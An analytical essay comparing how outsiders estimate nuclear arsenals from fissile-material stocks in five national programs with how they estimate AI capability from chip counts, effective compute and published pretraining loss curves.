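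Bravo was an extreme case. Most warheads in service today have yields of no more than several hundred kilotons, partly because one very large explosion is an inefficient way to cause damage. Eight warheads of 100 kilotons have the same total yield as one of 800 kilotons, but they can destroy twice the area if their targets are far enough apart. To compare arsenals, analysts therefore sometimes add up each warhead's yield to the power of two-thirds, a measure called equivalent megatonnage. This gives more weight to the number of warheads than a simple total of yields does, but analysts still need to know the yield of each type of warhead, which they can't get from a count of fissile material.

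The estimated number of warheads may also be wrong. A two-stage weapon can use more fissile material than a simple fission weapon, because it needs material for the first explosion and may use more in the second stage. If an analyst divides a stock by the amount needed for a simple bomb, but the state is building thermonuclear weapons, the analyst may overestimate the number of warheads and underestimate the yield of each. These errors partly offset each other when the analyst calculates total megatons, which can make a poor estimate look better than it is.

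A nuclear test offers an independent check, because monitoring stations around the world detect underground explosions and seismologists can estimate the yield from the strength of the signal and the local geology. But the yield alone doesn't identify the design. In 1952 the United States tested a 500-kiloton fission weapon that used no fusion, so a 200-kiloton test is compatible with more than one design. The design affects how many warheads a state can build, because a very powerful weapon that relies on fission alone needs a lot of fissile material. A state with a small stock could build only a few of these, but if it had mastered a two-stage design, it might be able to give a similar yield to a larger share of its arsenal.

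### Miniaturization

A state can also make its warheads small and light enough for a particular missile or aircraft. If it does this without changing the material per warhead or the yield, the analyst's estimates of both stay correct, but the estimate of which targets the state can hit and how quickly will be wrong.

The first American bombs were so heavy that only specially modified B-29 bombers could carry them. A state with bombs that heavy can threaten places within range of its heaviest aircraft, if those aircraft survive the other side's air defenses. Once its ten warheads are light enough for intercontinental missiles, they can reach another continent in about half an hour. The state's plutonium stockpile could have stayed at 80 kilograms throughout.

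Smaller design improvements also matter. A lighter warhead lets a missile the state already has fly farther, which can bring new cities into range, or lets the state put several warheads on one missile. The American Peacekeeper, which entered service in 1986, carried up to ten. An opponent would plan very differently for one missile with ten warheads than for ten missiles with one each, even though the number of warheads is the same. The single missile is an attractive target before launch, and after launch it can release more warheads than a defense can stop.

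To make a warhead smaller, a designer may have to accept a weaker explosion or use more plutonium than a bulkier bomb would need. A state might therefore replace its aircraft bombs with a smaller number of missile warheads. An analyst who followed only the warhead count would see the arsenal shrink even as it became more dangerous to distant countries.

It is just as easy to overestimate what a state can do with its material. A state may have enough plutonium for ten warheads and a missile with the range to reach its rival, but be unable to build a warhead that fits the missile and still works after the acceleration of launch and the heat and vibration of reentry. Test flights give some evidence of how much weight a missile can carry, and the government may release photographs of an object it describes as a warhead, but neither proves that a working weapon of that size exists. A state that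 wants to deter its enemies also has good reason to exaggerate its capabilities.

Missiles and aircraft are often better evidence than plutonium of how far a state can strike. They are large, states have to test them in the open, and satellites can photograph many of their bases. The first American and Soviet limits on strategic forces therefore applied to missile launchers.

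## Five nuclear programs judged by their material

Outsiders have misjudged nuclear programs both by getting the amount of fissile material wrong and by getting it right but misjudging what the designers could do with it. The fullest record concerns China, because the United States has declassified many of its forecasts and Chinese participants have since described what they were doing at the time.

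### China, 1964 to 1967

In April 1962 American intelligence agencies had no evidence of a Chinese plant making plutonium, so they calculated the earliest date at which China could have enough for a test. The calculation appears in *Chinese Communist Advanced Weapons Capabilities* (1962), which the State Department has since published. Based on early Soviet experience, the analysts assumed that China was making 30 tons of uranium metal a month. At that rate, China could have loaded a 200-ton reactor by about September 1961, brought it to full power early in 1962, and made enough plutonium for one test about a year later.

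That put the earliest possible test in early 1963. The analysts doubted that every stage would go smoothly and thought the test might come several years later. They did not believe China could have thermonuclear weapons by the end of the decade.

Spy planes then photographed a reactor at Baotou, in northern China. This discovery led analysts to expect that the first Chinese device would use plutonium, according to Burr's *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (2014). They knew China was also building an enrichment plant at Lanzhou, but thought it too small to supply a test. They estimated in *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963) that the Baotou reactor could supply one or two crude weapons a year.

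In August 1964, new photographs showed a tall tower and instrument bunkers at Lop Nur in western China, and the site looked as if it could be ready for a test in about two months. But CIA analysts believed that the Baotou reactor had started up in late 1963 at the earliest, and that China would need at least another 18 months to produce a device. The CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964) acknowledged that it made little sense to prepare a test site so long before there was anything to test. The analysts also considered whether China had a second reactor, since they had photographed only about half of the suitable locations. They trusted the material estimate and predicted a test after the end of 1964. China exploded its first device on October 16, seven weeks after the report.

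Samples the US Air Force collected after the test showed that the device had used highly enriched uranium. In November Thomas Hughes, who headed the State Department's intelligence bureau, told the secretary of state that nobody could satisfactorily explain where the uranium came from. Analysts had judged from photographs taken in September 1963 that the Lanzhou plant was not yet running, and most experts thought its single building could not enrich uranium to weapon grade. Hughes warned that forecasts of China's future strength would range from very low, if the Soviet Union had supplied the uranium, to very high, if China had another enrichment building that nobody had found. According to Burr, the uranium had come from Lanzhou.

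In 1964, analysts therefore misjudged China's stock of fissile material, not how many kilograms a Chinese device needed. They had reasoned carefully about plutonium, but China used uranium.

#### The thermonuclear test

Four months after China's first test, the agencies admitted in the CIA's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1965) that they had "no good basis" for estimating how much fissile material China was producing. They still expected China to have enough for a series of tests and at least a few bombs over the next two years, but thought it unlikely to develop a deliverable thermonuclear weapon "for several years".

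The Chinese government also expected to wait longer. Zhang (2024), in *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb*, reports that on February 3, 1965, a week before the American estimate, the ministry in charge set a goal of testing a hydrogen bomb in 1968. The minister had earlier told Premier Zhou Enlai that it would probably take three to five years. China carried out what Zhang counts as its first hydrogen bomb test on December 28, 1966. It carried out a much larger one on June 17, 1967, 32 months after its first nuclear test.

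Zhang's history suggests why the work went so fast. In December 1960, while the main weapons institute was busy with the atomic bomb, China set up a separate group at another institute to study thermonuclear theory. The group grew to nearly 40 people, and after four years the ministry merged it with the main design team. Satellites could not photograph the group's calculations, and the work used no fissile material, so even an accurate count of China's material would not have revealed it.

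A better estimate of the stock would not have revealed this progress. The Americans already believed that China had enough material for several tests. China could have used that material to try out thermonuclear ideas or to improve ordinary fission bombs, so the same stock was consistent with a thermonuclear test in 1967 or ten years later.

China's earlier tests gave better warning. UPI's *China says it fires H-bomb* (1967) describes how Western monitors had detected thermonuclear material in China's third test, in May 1966, and how the US Atomic Energy Commission reported it again after the test that December. Officials told UPI that a hydrogen bomb was "no surprise if true". The next day, however, Finney (1967) wrote in the *New York Times* article *Peking Test Blast a Surprise to U.S* that officials were somewhat surprised, because the test had come sooner than intelligence agencies generally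 predicted. Both accounts can be right, since officials knew China was working on a hydrogen bomb but not how close it was. By early estimates, the explosion yielded at least three megatons, about ten times as much as any earlier Chinese test.

#### Estimates of the arsenal afterward

Once China had shown what it could design, its supply of fissile material became more informative. In a National Intelligence Estimate of August 1967, the agencies judged that China could make megaton weapons but probably had only a few fission bombs. They expected a shortage of fissile material to limit warhead production for another year or two, until a new plutonium reactor reached full output. They had been wrong about when China would master the hydrogen bomb, but they could still reasonably argue that it would not have many of them soon.

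Other estimates based on the same plants were much higher. After the seventh Chinese test, Time magazine reported that Lanzhou could produce enough uranium for about 20 bombs a year and that China had as many as 80 in various stages of development. It cited American scientists who expected 100 Chinese hydrogen bombs by 1970.

In *The United States Intelligence Community's Assessment and Forecast of China's Nuclear Weapon* (2007), Zhan concludes, fairly, it seems, that American intelligence was wrong about the material used in China's first test and underestimated the country's thermonuclear progress, but got the program's overall outline right.

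### South Africa

South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons and part of a seventh, and dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. The treaty required it to declare its nuclear material to the IAEA, whose inspectors had to decide whether the declaration was complete. This gave them a rare chance to reconstruct the history of a weapons program from its material with the country's help.

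They could weigh the uranium South Africa showed them. Finding out whether it had made more was harder. According to a report by the IAEA to its 1992 general conference, the inspectors calculated a balance for uranium-235 and audited the records of the plants that had enriched and processed the uranium. The idea behind the balance is simple:

uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the waste + losses

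If an enrichment plant's product is smaller than the other figures imply, some may be missing. But the plant also leaves a great deal of uranium-235 in its waste. If the waste holds 5,000 kilograms of it and inspectors can measure that to within 1 percent, their estimate of how much uranium-235 is in the product is uncertain by 50 kilograms, or two significant quantities, even if every other measurement is perfect.

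The inspectors were also lucky that the plant's staff had kept 15 years of old papers they were supposed to have disposed of, according to the inspectors' recollections published by PNNL, an American government laboratory. Without those papers, the inspectors could not have judged whether the declaration was complete. They had specialists from several countries, including some from the FBI, check that the documents were as old as they appeared.

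The work had been going on for more than a year when President F. W. de Klerk told Parliament about the weapons on March 24, 1993. Von Baeckmann and Dillon, both of the IAEA's safeguards department, wrote in 1995 that the announcement complicated the inspectors' task, because they now had to find out what the uranium had been used for and confirm that no weapon remained. South Africa had already removed the uranium from its weapons and returned it to its ordinary stock, and the weight of that stock could not have shown that it had once been in six bombs.

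By September 1993 the IAEA had concluded that the amount of highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced was consistent with the amount declared, according to Harvard's Belfer Center. Its inspectors were still checking the production of low-enriched uranium. In August 1994 the agency confirmed that South Africa had dismantled the six weapons and the unfinished seventh. According to South African History Online, the program had destroyed many of its records, so the inspectors had to reconstruct its production history from thousands of pages of other documents.

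"Consistent" here means that any difference was within measurement error. A balance like this can't by itself rule out that a weapon's worth of uranium is missing. The inspectors' confidence also came from interviews, visits to former weapon sites and a government that wanted them to succeed.

South Africa's devices were simple and, by published estimates, each used considerably more uranium than the 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in a significant quantity. An analyst who knew the country's exact stock would still have overestimated its number of weapons by using 25 kilograms as the conversion factor.

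In 1977 Soviet and then American satellites photographed South African test shafts in the Kalahari Desert. China's test site at Lop Nur had turned out to be better evidence than the material estimate, but South Africa had dug its shafts before it had enough highly enriched uranium for a device, so an analyst who treated them as proof of a finished bomb would have been wrong.

### India, 1998

On May 11, 1998, India detonated three nuclear devices simultaneously under the desert at Pokhran. The government announced that one was thermonuclear, with a yield of about 45 kilotons, and that the combined yield was nearly 60 kilotons.

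David Albright, an American analyst who tracks fissile material, estimated that India had about 310 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium at the end of 1999, enough for around 65 weapons, with a range of 45 to 95. These figures could not show whether the thermonuclear device had worked, so attention turned to the test itself.

Seismologists abroad mostly estimated a combined yield of 10 to 15 kilotons, between a quarter and a sixth of the announced total. They had converted the size of the seismic signal into a yield with a relation of roughly this form:

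magnitude = a + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield)

The constant *a* depends on the rock around the explosion, and analysts have to estimate it from earlier tests in similar places. Because the magnitude scale is logarithmic, a small difference in *a* changes the estimated yield a lot. A yield of 60 kilotons should produce a magnitude only about half a unit higher than a yield of 10 to 15 kilotons. India had carried out only one earlier test, in 1974, so outsiders had little data for estimating *a*.

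Indian weapon scientists replied that the geology was unusual and that waves from the simultaneous explosions had partly canceled out. They also said that radioactive samples from the site confirmed the announced yield. In 2009 K. Santhanam, who had coordinated the test preparations for India's defense research organization, said publicly that the thermonuclear device had largely failed. He pointed out that the explosion had damaged its shaft much less than a 45-kiloton yield should have. R. Chidambaram, who had led the atomic energy department in 1998, and his successor Anil Kakodkar rejected this and stood by the original figure.

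The critics have the stronger public evidence, because several independent groups arrived at the lower yield and a senior participant agreed with them. The government's best evidence is in the radioactive samples, but India hasn't released enough of the data for outsiders to check. India announced two more tests on May 13, 1998, both of less than a kiloton, and has not tested since.

The Federation of American Scientists estimated in 2024 that India had enough weapon plutonium for 130 to 210 warheads and had built about 172. That estimate does not settle the dispute over the warheads' design. Indian officials have said that they can build weapons of up to 200 kilotons. If they are right, each warhead could destroy more than five times the area of a 15-kiloton one, by the two-thirds rule. An opponent could now be using the wrong factor to convert India's plutonium into destructive power without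 knowing it.

### North Korea

Inspectors left North Korea in April 2009, and outsiders have since had to estimate its material from a distance. Their estimates of its arsenal vary much more than estimates of India's.

Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos who visited North Korea's nuclear sites several times, estimated in 2021 that North Korea had 20 to 60 warheads, most likely about 45. The same year, researchers at the RAND Corporation and South Korea's Asan Institute put the number for 2020 at 67 to 116. In 2024, the Federation of American Scientists estimated that North Korea had enough material for as many as 90 warheads but had probably assembled around 50. In 2025, a researcher at the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, which the South Korean government funds, put the number at 127 to 150.

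Plutonium accounts for little of this disagreement. The stock of about 40 kilograms would be enough for five to ten warheads at 4 to 8 kilograms each. Almost all the estimated warheads beyond ten therefore depend on enriched uranium, which nobody outside the country has measured. In 2010 North Korea showed Hecker an enrichment hall at Yongbyon that it said held 2,000 centrifuges. Satellite images later showed that the building had doubled in size. Analysts also suspect that a plant at Kangson, near the capital, enriches uranium. In 2024 North Korea published photographs of an enrichment hall without saying where it was.

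An estimate of the uranium warheads has to multiply several guesses:

uranium warheads = centrifuges × yearly output of each × years of operation ÷ uranium per warhead

Analysts looking at the same photographs can reach warhead totals that differ by a factor of six if their estimates differ by a factor of two for the number of centrifuges, 1.5 for the output of each and two for the uranium in each warhead.

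Published estimates of North Korea's uranium stock vary widely. Hecker estimated that the country had 600 to 950 kilograms of highly enriched uranium at the end of 2020. In September 2025 South Korea's unification minister, Chung Dong-young, said the stock might be as large as 2,000 kilograms. Nearly five more years of production would account for some of the difference. At 90 percent enrichment, 2,000 kilograms would contain 1,800 kilograms of uranium-235, or 72 significant quantities.

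Even if analysts agreed on the size of North Korea's stock of fissile material, they still wouldn't know how many warheads the country has assembled, as the federation's figures of 50 and 90 show. Until North Korea lets inspectors in, nobody can say how much of the error in any estimate comes from the estimate of the stock and how much from converting it into a number of warheads.

#### Whether the warheads fit the missiles

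There is a separate dispute about whether North Korea can mount its warheads on missiles. In 2013 a member of the US Congress read out a line from a report by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, which said with "moderate confidence" that North Korea could put a nuclear weapon on a ballistic missile. The director of national intelligence responded that the other agencies did not all agree. In August 2017 the *Washington Post* reported that the DIA had concluded that North Korea could make warheads small enough for its missiles, including intercontinental ones.

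A few weeks later North Korea carried out its sixth and largest test. The South Korean government estimated the yield at about 50 kilotons, and analysts at 38 North, an American website that covers North Korea, estimated it at about 250. Even the lower estimate was well above the yield of any earlier North Korean test. But the test was underground, and the seismic signal did not show how much the device weighed.

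The remaining doubts, which estimates of North Korea's uranium can't settle, are mostly about long-range missiles. North Korea usually fires these almost straight up so that they land in nearby seas. Their warheads re-enter the atmosphere on a different path from the one they would take to the United States, so the tests don't fully show whether a warhead would survive. In January 2018 General Paul Selva, then the second-highest US military officer, said that North Korea had not yet demonstrated that its warheads could survive re-entry. Shorter flights are less demanding, so there is less reason to doubt that North Korea could hit South Korea or Japan.

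### Iran

Until June 2025, outsiders knew more about Iran's enriched uranium than about the enriched uranium of almost any other country of concern. Inspectors visited its declared enrichment plants regularly, and the IAEA published the results every three months. It reported 274.8 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent in February 2025 and 408.6 kilograms in May. It estimated that the stock had reached 440.9 kilograms by June 13, when Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites.

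States normally use uranium enriched above 60 percent in weapons, but reaching 60 percent takes most of the work of enriching natural uranium to weapon grade. The 440.9 kilograms contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Reports that Iran had enough for "ten bombs" came from this kind of calculation, which assumes Iran would enrich the material further.

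Estimates of how long Iran would need ranged from days to years, mainly because people were timing different things. In May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought Iran's breakout time, the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a first device, was probably less than a week. General Mark Milley, then the highest-ranking American officer, told Congress in 2023 that turning the uranium into a weapon would take several more months. In June 2025 CNN reported that Iran was up to three years from being able to build a weapon and deliver it to a target, according to people familiar with American intelligence. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said Iran could have a weapon within months, or within a year.

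Some of these people also disagreed about Iran's intentions. American intelligence agencies had concluded in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon and that its leader had not reauthorized the program it suspended in 2003. The IAEA had found in 2015 that Iran ran a coordinated effort to develop a nuclear device before the end of 2003, and that some work continued until 2009. It said this work had not gone beyond feasibility studies and acquiring certain technical skills. How much Iranian scientists had learned since then was much harder to establish than how much uranium Iran had.

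#### After the June 2025 attacks

The United States joined the bombing on June 22, and officials soon disagreed about how far it had set back the nuclear program. According to press reports, an early Defense Intelligence Agency assessment put the delay at a few months, whereas the Pentagon later said one to two years. Israel said it had killed at least 14 nuclear scientists. Their deaths may have slowed work on a weapon, though outsiders did not know which skills the surviving scientists had.

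After the attacks, outsiders could also no longer rely on the stock figure. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July, and inspectors lost access to the bombed enrichment sites. In November 2025 the agency reported that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the enriched uranium, meaning it could no longer connect its earlier measurements to the material's current location. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, said he believed that most of the material was still at the damaged sites, but he based this on satellite images and other indirect evidence, since nobody from the agency had opened the containers.

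An analyst in late 2026 who still starts from 440.9 kilograms therefore has to make assumptions about what happened afterward. Some containers may lie under rubble, and Iran may have moved others. If it also kept centrifuges at a secret site, it could have enriched part of the stock further. Before the attacks, the main uncertainty was how quickly Iran could turn a known stock into a weapon. The old estimates of breakout time depended on knowing the stock, so they became much less reliable once it was in doubt.

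### How often the counts set an upper limit

A count of fissile material should at least set an upper limit on how many weapons a state can have. In South Africa it would have done so, though the limit would have been higher than the actual number of weapons. In June 2025 Iran had enough material for ten weapons but no known weapon, so the limit was very loose. The estimated arsenals of India and North Korea are smaller than their estimated stocks allow, but this is weak evidence that the limit holds, because nobody outside those governments knows the true number of weapons and analysts usually base arsenal estimates partly on stock estimates.

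Judging by material clearly failed in China's case. The American estimate of August 1964 implied that China probably had no material for a bomb, and China exploded one within two months. The estimate covered only the plants that analysts knew about and believed to be running. North Korea's suspected enrichment sites and Iran's missing containers raise the same problem today. An analyst who wants a true upper limit on a country's material has to add an allowance for material that nobody has found, which may be larger than the known stock.

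When analysts learned about the quality of a design, they relied on evidence other than the count. Fallout showed that China was working on thermonuclear weapons, and seismic signals raised the doubts about India's. South Africa's president disclosed the number of weapons his country had built. These sources became available only after a state had tested a device or decided to talk. Iran has done neither, so outsiders must judge its design skill mainly from documents and intelligence about work it did many years ago.

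## How algorithms change what a stock of chips can produce

An analyst can estimate how many warheads a state could build by dividing the weight of its plutonium by the amount in each warhead. To estimate what a company's chips can produce, the analyst must first convert the chips into training compute, then adjust for how efficiently the developer's methods use that compute.

### From chips to training compute

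Take a developer with 100,000 chips, each of which can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. The numbers are illustrative, though the speed is close to that of an H100 working with 16-bit numbers. The developer trains one model for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, at a utilization of 40 percent, meaning that the chips achieve 40 percent of their peak rate on average:

100,000 chips × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

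A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 32,000 of these chips for the same 90 days.

Outsiders may be able to count the chips, but they usually have to guess the other factors that determine how much computation the chips perform, such as utilization and number format. Utilization stays well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and because a run stops and restarts when hardware fails. Speed depends on the number format. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, which are more precise. H100-equivalents use the 8-bit rate, so a developer that trains with 16-bit numbers gets only about half the operations that an analyst using that unit would expect.

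Small errors in these guesses multiply, so assumptions that are not extreme can still lead to very different estimates. Suppose an outsider knows that a data center holds exactly 100,000 H100s. If the developer used half of them for 60 days, with 16-bit numbers and 30 percent utilization, the run took about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If it used all of them for 120 days, with 8-bit numbers and 50 percent utilization, the run took about 10²⁷ FLOP, or 13 times as much.

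### Effective compute

The second calculation uses effective compute:

E = A × C

Here C is the training compute and A is the efficiency of the developer's methods compared with some baseline, such as the best methods of an earlier year. E is the compute needed to train an equally good model with the baseline methods.

Suppose a result once took 10²⁶ FLOP, or 32,000 of the chips above for 90 days. If A triples, the same result takes a third of the compute, or about 10,700 chips for 90 days. A monitor who still believes it takes 32,000 would conclude that a rival with 15,000 chips has less than half of what it needs, when it has more than enough. If the rival has 32,000 chips, it can train a model that would once have taken 96,000.

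In a nuclear estimate, the figure for material per warhead has the same effect. That figure is secret, but it is a definite weight. A is harder to pin down because it compares two models that are "equally good", and whether they are equally good depends on the test. A new method might triple efficiency at writing computer code and do little for translation. Many improvements also help large runs more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example of an improvement that multiplies efficiency by 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and by 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP. The single value of 3 used above is therefore a simplification.

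### Boosting and more efficient training

Each of the weapon refinements described earlier has a rough counterpart in AI. Boosting gets more yield from each kilogram of fissile material, much as more efficient training gets more capability from each chip.

Mixture of experts is one design that makes training more efficient. An ordinary model uses all its weights to process each token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. A mixture-of-experts model has many groups of weights, and a small component selects a few of them for each token. If the model uses only an eighth of its weights for any one token, it can store far more information than an ordinary model that uses the same amount of computation per token.

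As with boosting, a developer can use the gain in more than one way. If its methods become three times as efficient, it can train a better model on the same chips, or train an equally good one on a third of them and use the rest for other work. An outsider could learn that the developer has the improvement without learning which option it chose.

Unlike boosted warheads, which need a continuing supply of tritium, a more efficient training method needs no supplies. Once engineers have written it into their software, they can use it in every later run, and satellite images of the building and its cooling fans would look the same as before.

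The results are also harder to measure in AI. Seismologists can estimate the yield of a boosted weapon in kilotons, and the two-thirds rule then gives the area it could destroy. No similar rule predicts from effective compute how well a system can do something such as find flaws in other people's software.

### Miniaturization and smaller models

Miniaturization lets a missile carry a warhead that once needed a heavy bomber. The closest counterpart in AI is a small model that does the work of a much larger one, because the small model can run on cheaper, more widely available hardware.

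The main obstacle to running a large model on modest hardware is memory. A model with 400 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 400 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so running the model requires at least five of them. A model with 20 billion weights takes up 20 gigabytes and fits on the graphics card of a powerful desktop computer.

Making the model small can cost extra at the training stage. A common rule of thumb for training compute is

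training compute ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

where a mixture-of-experts model counts only the weights that are active for each token. By this rule, a developer can halve the number of weights and double the text without changing the training compute. But beyond a certain point, more text makes up for missing weights less and less well. A developer that wants a small model to match a larger one may then have to spend more compute on training than the larger one took, and gets the money back because the small model is cheaper to run. Weapon designers can face a similar trade when a compact warhead needs more plutonium than a bulky one.

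Shrinking a warhead and shrinking a model are poorly matched in other respects. A smaller warhead still needs a missile, and analysts have often learned more from watching missiles than from estimating plutonium. A small model can run on computers that people already own, so outsiders have nothing comparable to watch. Shrinking a model also increases the number that can run at once, whereas a lighter warhead gives the state no extra plutonium. A model with a twentieth of the weights takes roughly a twentieth of the operations per token, so the same data center can run about 20 times as many copies. And because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation), the compute spent on the small model alone may be a poor guide to what it can do.

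### Later refinement and reinforcement learning

Nuclear states keep improving their designs after the first successful test. AI developers also do a lot of work on a model after pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. Much of that work is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Reinforcement learning works especially well where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming.

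Reinforcement learning does much more than refine models. It produced the first reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering. After OpenAI introduced them in September 2024, the best scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose more than twice as fast as those of models without such reasoning.

Some of that gain came from extra compute, because reinforcement learning runs on chips, so an outsider who credits the whole improvement to better methods will put A too high. A new version of a warhead, by contrast, doesn't have to contain more plutonium. Reasoning models also use more compute to answer each question. Their owners can often get better answers from the same weights by letting the model work for longer, while a finished warhead's maximum yield is fixed. Training compute therefore only partly determines a reasoning model's performance.

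On one reading of the scores, developers gained from reinforcement learning at different times. In late 2026 the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while progress at Anthropic did so only in late 2025. Others attribute Anthropic's acceleration mainly to AI systems that help with its research, but nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic moved to large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did. If so, for about a year two of the world's leading developers got quite different amounts of capability from a given number of chips, and a count of their chips would not have shown the difference.

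### The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published

Developers have usually kept their best measure of pretraining secret. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published this measure for the company's models going back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He accepted that this would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but he wanted developers to adopt the measure as a basis for shared safety limits.

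The measure is pretraining loss. For each token in a text, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. If *p* is the probability it gave to the one that actually came next, then

loss = average of −ln(*p*) over all tokens

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it one quarter has a loss of 1.39. Lower is better. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero, but nobody can predict real text perfectly, and the lowest achievable loss is unknown. Perplexity, in Pachocki's title, is the same measure on another scale, and log-perplexity is the loss itself.

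Better prediction also means better compression, because a text takes fewer bits to store when a model assigns it a high probability. Pachocki thinks modern AI's intelligence comes from training a compressor on a vast amount of data, and that other techniques mostly make use of that intelligence. Whether or not he is right, a model that can follow a proof can predict its next line more accurately.

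#### What the trends show

OpenAI measured its models' loss on some of its own program code that it had kept out of the training data. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, released in 2026, reached 0.761. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation organization METR, fitted two straight lines to the released models' losses. In this fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

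Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later, and concludes that almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from work done after pretraining. The exact shape of the loss curve is somewhat uncertain, because OpenAI used only a small amount of test code and its models changed how they divide text into tokens, which can affect the figures.

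Loss is a closer measure of effective compute than a chip count is, because a developer can lower it with either more compute or better methods, but the curve can't show which of the two caused a fall. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a mundane explanation for the drop at OpenAI. It suggests that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and when it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and a stock of underused compute at once. On that account, both A and C rose suddenly, and an outsider who had watched the chips arrive would have expected the improvement much earlier.

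#### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and argued that loss is an excellent research tool but has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, including that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning at all.

His evidence combines loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges the results of many tests into one number. Epoch AI set the index's arbitrary scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. When it launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of tasks models could complete. The table gives the figures reported by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

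| Model | Developer | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies' losses are not comparable because each company used its own data and units. Among OpenAI's models, o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. That gain is about four doublings in task length by Epoch AI's rough conversion. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of it to reinforcement learning.

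GPT-4.5 was larger than OpenAI's earlier models and had a clearly lower loss than o3, yet it scored 12 points lower. An analyst who ranked the two models by the strength of their pretraining would have put them in the wrong order.

Kaplan wrote the article to persuade a competitor that limits on loss alone would not work. But the loss figures for OpenAI's models come from OpenAI, and Anthropic tested the public versions of all the OpenAI models, so the settings Anthropic chose for its own models don't affect the comparison between GPT-4o and o3.

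Kaplan, quoted in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), concludes that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) uses a thought experiment that illustrates why loss doesn't give an upper bound. If a model gave the letter Z a probability of zero, its loss on any text containing a Z would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

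The first half is less certain, because a strong base model does not guarantee a correspondingly strong finished one. An unreleased Anthropic model from August 2026 had a loss of 0.238 and scored 175.8, while Claude Opus 5.5 had a worse loss, 0.243, but scored 177.4. The difference in scores is small, though, and the August model may have had less training after the first stage.

Pretraining and reinforcement learning can also partly replace each other. Kaplan expects that if developers agreed to cap pretraining, they would train smaller base models and use much more reinforcement learning. An outsider who estimated only pretraining compute would then miss the added reinforcement learning.

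### How much compute the 2026 Claude models used

On the day Kaplan's article appeared, another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Claude. He said Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many with far less. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, 32,000 chips could have trained any one of those models in 90 days.

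In another LessWrong thread, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) writes that McCandlish's figure includes reinforcement learning. This rules out the simplest explanation, that Anthropic had just moved compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

McCandlish attributed many of the recent gains to better algorithms, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also believes that Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its competitors do, though he acknowledges having no access to their data. If he is right, the conversion factor is not similar for everyone, even among leading American companies. Most governments presumably know even less about these companies' methods than people inside a rival laboratory do.

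#### Whether the largest models used more

In the same LessWrong thread, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the compute behind large models, replied that the statement covers only most of the models. Anthropic's largest, Mythos and Fable, could therefore have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and Nesov thinks Opus 5.5 probably did too. The frontier models below 10²⁶ FLOP would then be earlier versions of Opus, such as 4.5 to 4.8.

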